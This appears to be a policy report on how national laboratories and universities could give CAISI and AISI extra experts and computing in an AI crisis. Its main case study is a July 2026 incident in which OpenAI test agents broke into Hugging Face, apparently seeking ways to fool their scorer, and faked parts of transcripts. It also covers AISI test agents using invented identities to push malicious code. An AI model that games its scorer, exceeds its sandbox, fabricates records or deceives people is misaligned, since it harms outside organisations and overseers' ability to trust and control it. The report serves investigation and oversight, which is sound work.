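# National laboratories and university networks as surge capacity for AI crises

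## What surge capacity means and why small AI institutes need it

Surge capacity is the extra people, computers and legal authority that an organisation can call on quickly and release afterwards. Hospitals plan for it when they arrange to borrow nurses and beds during an epidemic. In AI policy, the term concerns the small government bodies that test advanced AI, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) caused serious harm or seemed about to, these institutes would need far more experts and computers than they have, within days. They might call on reserves such as the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy, the public AI supercomputers of both countries, and the universities whose researchers hold government grants.

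Surge capacity differs from permanent staffing because the extra people leave when the crisis ends. It also differs from the fixed-term posts that the US government has recently expanded. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places fellows in federal offices, describes one such programme, called Tech Force. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce, has used it since 2025 to place technologists in federal offices for limited tours. These tours last a year or two, so they do little to help an office of twenty in a week when it suddenly has work for two hundred.

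Ordinary research collaboration often involves the same outside experts as surge capacity, but it is slower. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, announced a research partnership with CAISI in February 2025. The partnership's first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, came out more than a year and a half later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. That pace is tolerable for a benchmark but far too slow for an emergency. In a crisis, the key measure is mobilisation time, the number of days from a request for help to the first finding that decision-makers can use. Standby arrangements are meant to shorten it by letting an institute call on named people or machines at short notice under an agreement made beforehand.

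### The four things any surge needs

A surge needs people, legal authority, access to the failing model and its records, and computers.

Surge staff need the right skills, and a crisis could call for many different ones. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Cambridge fellowship programme ERA, sorts AI security experts into eight groups, including model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), hardware engineering and data forensics. An institute with a couple of dozen staff cannot keep several good people in each group.

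The government needs legal authority to put outsiders to work and some legal power over the company whose model has failed. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. American law also gives the government little power over the company. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026, but White House staff stressed in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of models.

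Investigators want more access than an account on the company's website gives them. They want the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they can run the model under controlled conditions and inspect it. They also want logs showing what instructions the model received, which tools it used, and what the company's monitoring flagged and when. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, but investigators may never get the logs, because those stay with whoever was running that particular copy.

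Surge capacity includes computers because a model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. If a failure occurs in one run out of a thousand, investigators must repeat the task about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a single run of a long task can take hours. The computers must also be secure enough to hold model weights that cost a company a great deal to produce and that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal.

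A shortage in any one of the four can hold up the other three. If all four can proceed in parallel, mobilisation takes roughly as long as the slowest, plus the time for the analysis. If they have to happen in sequence, the delays add up. A professor might agree to help on the first day, wait several months for a security clearance, and only then find out that the company's lawyers have not released the logs. So a reserve that is strong in only one of the four, such as one with a very large supercomputer, may add nothing in the first fortnight.

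### CAISI and AISI in late 2026

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The older initials are still more familiar. According to Horizon, its mandate is to lead evaluations of model capabilities that bear on national security, including cyberattack and biology, and it works through voluntary agreements with the companies that build frontier models. It had no statute of its own in June 2026, when the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

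*Building AI Surge Capacity* put CAISI's staff at slightly over 20 in late 2025. Some staff have left, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, so the number may well be lower now. The same story gives the budget as $10 million a year and reports that a new director lasted only days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that this will bias the centre's findings in the industry's favour, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

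AISI is much larger. ABC News reported that the $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took its present name in February 2025, and by then had a technical staff of around a hundred. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament gives it powers over AI companies, and it sees unreleased models because the companies agree to show them. The two institutes therefore have much the same legal position despite their different budgets. Both are also small beside the firms they test. *Building AI Surge Capacity* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have hundreds of researchers working on safety, alignment and security.

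### Who would lead a response

The US government reorganized its AI offices twice in 2026. The June order and a companion national security memorandum gave security agencies the lead, after the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. On Horizon's reading, the Treasury took on a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding directives to civilian agencies. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role, and the memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department. In July the White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE, an initiative under the order to coordinate the response to cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The memorandum also told OPM to create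 an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside experts that would in effect be surge capacity.

The second rearrangement followed the summer's incidents. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, as AFP noted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who directs OPM. Kupor's seat matters for surge capacity because his agency is responsible for the strategic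 reserve.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. The 120 days end around 12 February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, though no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

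None of this settles who would take command in a crisis. The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter asks it to review how companies report incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, which falls well short of running an emergency. In practice, agencies would probably keep their existing roles, with the FBI investigating intrusions, CISA defending civilian networks, the NSA protecting classified ones, and the White House settling disputes. The Justice Department has also created a task force to coordinate AI-related prosecutions, and ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026) describes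 it as the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

Clayton talks as though he has the lead. He wants the public to see government as "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported his example, in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. He said officials immediately told the company to help the affected bodies patch their systems. Mandatory reporting is under consideration, but for now the government relies on the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the accord's signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover companies' internal practices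 and give outside investigators no right of entry.

Under Britain's general emergency doctrine, one department leads the response to each type of emergency, and ministers meet in the Cabinet Office briefing rooms, known as COBR, if the emergency grows. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is the natural lead for a failing AI model, with AISI as its technical arm. The National Cyber Security Centre would probably run the technical side of the response to a hack. This arrangement is tidier on paper than the American one, but no large AI emergency has tested it yet.

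### Three crises that need different help

When someone steals a frontier model's weights, investigators first have to establish, as in other espionage cases, who broke in and whether they took a complete copy. The FBI and NSA already have people for that. It is harder to determine what the thief can now do with the model. The company can't patch a stolen copy or ban its user, and the thief can try to retrain it until the safeguards are gone. To find out what the thief could gain this way, someone has to retrain a legitimate copy and measure the result, which takes machine-learning specialists and a fair amount of computing. Getting a legitimate copy should be easy, since the company is the victim and still has the original. Secrecy is the likely obstacle, because what the government knows about the thief will be classified and an outside specialist may need a clearance to hear it.

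When somebody uses a model to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, the model may have worked as its makers expected. Investigators urgently need to know whether its answers gave the attacker something hard to find elsewhere, and whether other users are asking for the same thing. Those are questions about chemistry, biology or network security, so a laboratory scientist with a security clearance is more useful than an expert on neural networks, and the computing needs are modest. The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which is why Horizon names them as possible homes for classified evaluations. Investigators would also need to search the company's conversation logs, which is awkward because the logs are full of innocent customers' questions. Scale AI found in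 its chemistry benchmark that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, FedScoop reported, so a search for refused requests would miss much of the relevant evidence.

An AI agent that acts outside its instructions poses the most purely technical problem. The best-known case is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the visa applications are a mild one. The government needs a forensic analysis of what the model did, why, and whether it will do it again. Investigators can use logs to find out what it did. To answer the other two questions, they have to recreate the circumstances, run the model many times, change one thing and run it again. This kind of crisis creates all four needs at once, and the company that holds the model and the records may also be at fault.

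### The case for surging, and the case against

In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI and its partners thought the United States could plausibly face a crisis centred on AI within two to five years. One of their examples was an autonomous agent escaping its constraints, and a version of that happened eight months later.

They argue for surge capacity over permanent hiring first because hundreds of specialists at salaries that compete with the private sector would be prohibitively expensive, and federal pay ceilings probably rule it out anyway. The argument about pay ceilings is stronger than the one about cost. The cost is certainly prohibitive for CAISI, whose $10 million would give a hundred specialists $100,000 each and leave nothing for computing. But two hundred people at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which is trivial in the federal budget and not far above what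 Britain already seems to spend on AISI. The obstacles are the pay rules and the lack of will to change them.

Their other arguments are stronger. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, and the people with the most current knowledge work on those models, mostly outside government. A permanent team also commits an agency to the threats it had in mind when it hired, whereas a reserve can send biologists one year and network engineers the next. They also argue that a reserve can respond faster, but only if it is prepared in advance. Otherwise, the three-to-six-month hiring routes apply, and a surge is no faster than filling a vacancy.

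But outsiders lack context. A newcomer does not know which tests the institute ran last month, how the previous version of the model behaved, or which engineer at the company to call. One of the few people already running the response has to explain. If forty outsiders each need an hour of staff time a day, a staff of twenty loses two hours per person every day during the crisis.

A reserve also decays without exercises. Clearances lapse, members change employers, and the testing software changes. The problem is worse in AI than in firefighting, because an expert who last handled a frontier model in spring may not recognise the tools in use by winter. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges this and proposes a national reserve corps with regular joint exercises, the only one of its six recommendations that it thinks might close the gap alone. But exercises cost money every year, which reduces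 the saving that made a reserve attractive.

Companies also have expertise, but they may refuse to lend their best people when they need them most, and many of those people hold shares in the firm under investigation. Both problems are less likely at national laboratories and universities, which is a good reason to ask them first, even if their staff know the newest models less well.

Both sides of the argument assume a permanent core staff that can brief the newcomers, divide up the work and judge the results. AISI probably has one. CAISI had slightly over 20 people a year ago and has an acting director with another full-time job, so the United States might well spend the first days of a surge working out whom the newcomers report to.

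## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: what the investigation took

The Hugging Face intrusion began during OpenAI's tests of its agents' hacking ability. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. It is also the best-documented AI emergency so far, because OpenAI and a team of outside researchers both published long accounts of it.

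### From the intrusion to the published account

OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At that point the company knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model was driving it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

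OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether the attack had exposed its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its research network, but nothing in the alert linked the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were the likely attackers and announced this the next day.

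| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely cause | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly | 10 |
| 29 July | Outside researchers get access to OpenAI's records | 18 |
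| 1 August | They submit a first draft to OpenAI | 21 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports | 46 |

OpenAI made its first internal finding about a day after its alert, and the full account was published 37 days after that. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the company was still investigating. Governments could learn by 21 July who had attacked Hugging Face, but unless OpenAI briefed them privately, they had to wait until late August to learn why the agents did it.

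A reserve of outside experts could not have shortened the nine days before OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI did not yet know it needed help. It had earlier chances to notice the problem. On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, responders traced it to the same hacking test, ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the agents offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

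### Who took part

Hugging Face's security staff reconstructed their side of the attack. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware and rebuilt a timeline of around 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Running the model locally also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Outside forensic specialists helped, according to Dubach's personal blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face had published a technical timeline by 28 July, when the software developer Willison (2026) listed it on his blog.

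OpenAI describes its response as involving the whole company, but it gives no headcount. It hired outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, which checked its key findings. It also worked with JFrog, a software supplier whose product the agents had exploited. It turned to two nonprofits for help with the models' behaviour: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them.

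The two reports do not name CAISI, AISI, a national laboratory or a university among the investigators. A government body may have helped privately, and law enforcement had Hugging Face's complaint, but the public record does not describe what either did. AISI appears in OpenAI's announcement of 21 July only because it had previously tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Members of Congress sent questions, and on 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointing out that a model's safeguards can prevent defenders from using it for forensic work.

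### Six days on OpenAI's premises

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, started that evening, and spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. That is about 18 person-days, plus the time they spent writing elsewhere. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during the visits.

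The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions. These were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The researchers could not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. METR had earlier set out what a complete investigation would cover, including the causes in training, and acknowledged that one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

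Getting the records took longer than anything else. The researchers needed the agents' transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning, and the contents of a message board the agents had improvised, where about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. After the researchers asked for more, it supplied about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the final day, the complete message board. The researchers submitted a draft on 1 August but warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

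On 3 August the researchers proposed collecting a much broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to proceed with the data already collected, because assembling the rest would take substantial extra time. After the second visit, on 5–6 August, both sides checked how much was missing, and OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. It then collected many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers got nearly complete records on 15 August, 17 days after they first arrived, even though OpenAI was cooperating.

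Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. In each of twelve sweeps, the model went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. It listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then examined the highest-rated passages and a random sample, and wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. The researchers spot-checked as much of this as they could. To make the work possible, OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also had to switch off the model's cyber safeguards for them, because they had run into the same obstacle as Hugging Face.

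The method had serious weaknesses. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often took the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Copies of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also made up about 5% of the attackers, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. For three of the twelve sweeps, they had no time to read much of the final analysis. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. More trained readers, from universities or anywhere else, would have helped at this stage.

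On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. The outside team, Wijk and colleagues, later concluded instead that the roughly 700 agents in the attack seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automatic scoring worked. Many of them had impossible tasks, and the group was looking for a general way to fool the scorer. That motive is more worrying because such a trick would have worked across the whole test.

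OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what the team published, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from the removals they marked, OpenAI took out nothing important to them. But an investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid offending the company, and a government would want to know how much that had affected the report.

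### The tasks

The two reports and Hugging Face's work show ten tasks that investigators either did or would have needed to do.

1. **Trace the attack to its source.** Security engineers at the two companies did this by comparing credentials, server addresses and accounts. It took about a day once OpenAI had its alert.
2. **Stop the agents and save the evidence.** OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. It reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, but found another copy still running on 29 July.
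3. **Reconstruct what happened to the victim.** This takes people who know the victim's systems, along with its logs, and Hugging Face had finished a public version 15 days after the attack ended.
4. **Find and warn other victims.** OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services in the course of the attack. It also reported software flaws to JFrog, which had to fix them.
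5. **Collect the agents' records and check that they are complete.** Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and tried to find who had written each one. In the final set of transcripts they found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more.
6. **Put the records in order and look for forgeries.** The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent had checked a clock. They also found that agents had faked parts of at least 96 transcripts, all apparently in small experiments.
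7. **Search the records.** Somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, write instructions for the model that does the searching, and recognise when its answers are wrong.
8. **Explain the behaviour.** The team did this by reading the agents' reasoning in context and asking OpenAI's researchers how they had set up the tests.
9. **Find out whether it will happen again.** The outside team could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.
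10. **Write an account that others can use.** The team finished its last visit on 16 August, sent OpenAI a revised report on 19 August, and went through two rounds of comments and redactions before publishing on 26 August.

Security firms routinely do the first four tasks, and OpenAI could hire one. The next five need people who understand how AI agents behave, and for those OpenAI relied on its own staff and three visitors. The ninth matters most to a government deciding whether a model can go back into use, and neither report contains an answer to it. OpenAI sensibly contained the model by locking it away, but this also made the most important evidence inaccessible.

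The outside team took three days to mobilise if a draft with heavy warnings counts as a usable finding, and four weeks if only a reliable account does. Both figures are measured from the agreement on 29 July, which understates the time, because OpenAI must have asked for help before then. Neither report gives the date of that request.

### AISI's own incident

AISI had a smaller, separate emergency in the same month, which shows what permanent staff can do with records they already hold. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had set seven models to work on simulated networks in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents began acting against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities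 to persuade a volunteer to approve it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within minutes, the staff running the test began reading the agent's activity, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the next few days they scanned all 122 runs automatically and had experts read them. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that the institute published its findings on 4 August. The institute also published a technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons said was 35 pages long. Publication came seven days after the alert, compared with 38 days for OpenAI.

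Much of the difference is due to size. AISI had 122 runs to examine, while OpenAI's outside team had about 1,300 transcripts, and a single agent accounted for most of the bad behaviour at AISI. AISI's staff had also designed the test, held all the logs and already had permission to use the models without their safeguards, so they did not need to negotiate access. Even so, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it was still checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour.

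In a crisis at a company, AISI's staff would lose most of those advantages. They would have more colleagues than the three researchers had on 29 July, but they would still have to wait for the company to hand over its records. AISI was also investigating its own mistake, so it asked METR to do an independent review. In early August, OpenAI and the British government were therefore relying on the same nonprofit for an outside view.

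## AI work at the US Department of Energy laboratories

The national laboratories played no publicly known part in the Hugging Face investigation, but they are among the largest pools of scientists the US government can call on. Contractors, mostly universities and engineering firms, run nearly all of the 17 laboratories for the Department of Energy. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia look after the country's nuclear weapons and answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department. The other 14 mostly do research on energy, materials, physics, biology and computing, although several also do classified work.

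According to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill from Senator Manchin's office, the laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, all with decades of experience in the computing that underlies AI. That can't be true of all of them, since many are chemists and reactor engineers. A count of AI specialists is harder to find. If only one in a hundred could help to examine a misbehaving AI agent, that would be 400 people, or nearly twenty times CAISI's staff in late 2025. That proportion is a guess and may be too high.

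### Laboratory work that bears on a crisis

The Department of Energy (2024) says on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that its staff test whether models can be made to give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks on the power grid. They also build testbeds where developers can safely try new AI tools, and assess how good models are at science.

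Most of this would help in a crisis where somebody had used a model to build a weapon, because few people outside the laboratories could judge how much the model's answers had helped someone build a nuclear device. The weapons laboratories also use AI. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI tools for threat detection at Sandia, work at Livermore on tracking weapons proliferation and protecting critical infrastructure, and OpenAI's reasoning models running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Staff who use a model every day know how it usually behaves, but few will have had to find out why it failed to follow its instructions.

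Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, does work closer to that problem. Its researcher Nathan Hodas co-leads a team called BASE with a colleague at Lawrence Berkeley. In October 2026 the department published the team's Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance that AI coding assistants can draw on (ExecutiveGov, 2026). It covers AI safety and the evaluation and monitoring of agents, so a scientist could ask an assistant to check software for safety problems. The team has clearly thought about how agents go wrong, but writing guidance is very different from working through 1,300 transcripts of agents that broke into another company.

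### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI can already reach some of these people through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up the taskforce on 20 November 2024. The Department of Energy's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists ten member laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. The other founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to an update to NIST's version of the announcement, which does not name the new members.

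The members lend the taskforce experts, equipment and other resources. Together they develop tests for AI models, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. The Pacific Northwest laboratory sent Hodas and Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads its work on AI literacy (PNNL, 2024). If the other nine laboratories also sent two people each, their delegation would total about twenty, all with other jobs.

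The public knows very little about what TRAINS has tested, and NIST's updated announcement lists no completed tests. CAISI itself had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that evaluators from across government may take part and regularly give feedback through TRAINS, but not how many of the 40 evaluations involved laboratory staff. Some of the work is probably classified, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its results, so outsiders cannot tell whether TRAINS members have practised working as a team or only meet regularly.

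Even regular meetings would save time in an emergency, because CAISI's staff would know whom to call at Livermore. But TRAINS falls short of a standby arrangement. Its published description doesn't require any laboratory to release staff at short notice, so a laboratory manager with a deadline could refuse.

### How the NNSA tested Claude for nuclear knowledge

The best-documented case of laboratories and an AI developer testing a model together began in April 2024. Anthropic asked the NNSA to assess whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The company could not answer this alone because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. NNSA staff red-teamed the models in a secure environment for a year. The partners were also looking for ways to use Claude safely on top secret systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

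After that year, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than reactors, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated test prompts from examples supplied by the NNSA. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

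The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80. The lack of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence of a low error rate than it looks, especially for a service where nearly all conversations are harmless.

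Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

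The project took 16 months from the first assessments to the announcement in August 2025. A crisis response could not wait that long, but most of the time went to work that would not have to be repeated. The NNSA now has staff who have attacked a frontier model, a secure place to do it, and an agreement with one developer on what each side may see.

The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic would not reveal its users' conversations, so they worked with invented ones. This would not work in an emergency, because investigators trying to establish whether someone got real help with a weapon would need that person's actual conversations and somebody with a clearance to read them. The project gave the NNSA no practice at such an investigation or with agents that take actions on their own.

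### Agreements on classified testing

CAISI has tried to make this kind of access routine. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. NIST says the agreements support testing in classified environments, and that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. An agency that already had such a model would avoid the obstacle that held up Hugging Face and the outside researchers at OpenAI.

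The agreements also cover other research, and NIST says they were drafted to allow a quick response to advances in AI, so they might cover an emergency. But they are voluntary, and NIST's announcement does not mention the records that took Wijk and colleagues 17 days to obtain, so a company could share its model on the first day and still withhold the logs for a month.

The government also has to decide who does the classified work, and the laboratories are not guaranteed a role. The June 2026 executive order put the NSA's director in charge of a classified benchmark for models' cyberattack abilities. Developers who take part give the government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets this standard and decides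 which models meet it. Liu would bring in outside assessors from four research centres that work for the Defense Department, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Like most national laboratories, these centres are FFRDCs, but none belongs to the Department of Energy. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers.

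### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' largest AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which focuses on scientific discovery. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy took charge of building it. It is meant to double the productivity of American research by giving scientists AI models, computing and data on a shared platform. By a summit in July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and the department had selected 278 projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Companies have committed a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

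Very little of the laboratories' AI work is about AI going wrong. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that those two weapons laboratories would lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Oak Ridge leads nine projects and contributes to 32 more, on subjects that include reactors, water and scientific computing, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. The Genesis Mission's defence work also uses AI as a tool. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that one of the challenges added in July was to speed up the design of weapons components with AI agents.

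Genesis could still add crisis capacity indirectly. About 70 organisations have joined its consortium, so laboratory managers now know people at many of the companies that might one day need investigating. Researchers also learn transferable skills from some of the scientific work. At Oak Ridge, they connected Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves code, to the Frontier supercomputer. They found that its output was less useful unless they defined its goals carefully and rewarded correctness. Someone who has spent months designing scoring rules for a coding agent is well placed to understand how OpenAI's agents tried to fool their scorer.

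The same people can't do both jobs at once, though. Hodas represented Pacific Northwest on the TRAINS taskforce when it began, and may still do so. He now also leads the Genesis team that works on AI safety and agent evaluation, so in a crisis CAISI and Genesis would both want him. One person's overlapping roles are weak evidence about a workforce of 40,000, but they are what one would expect if the laboratories had few specialists in how AI agents behave.

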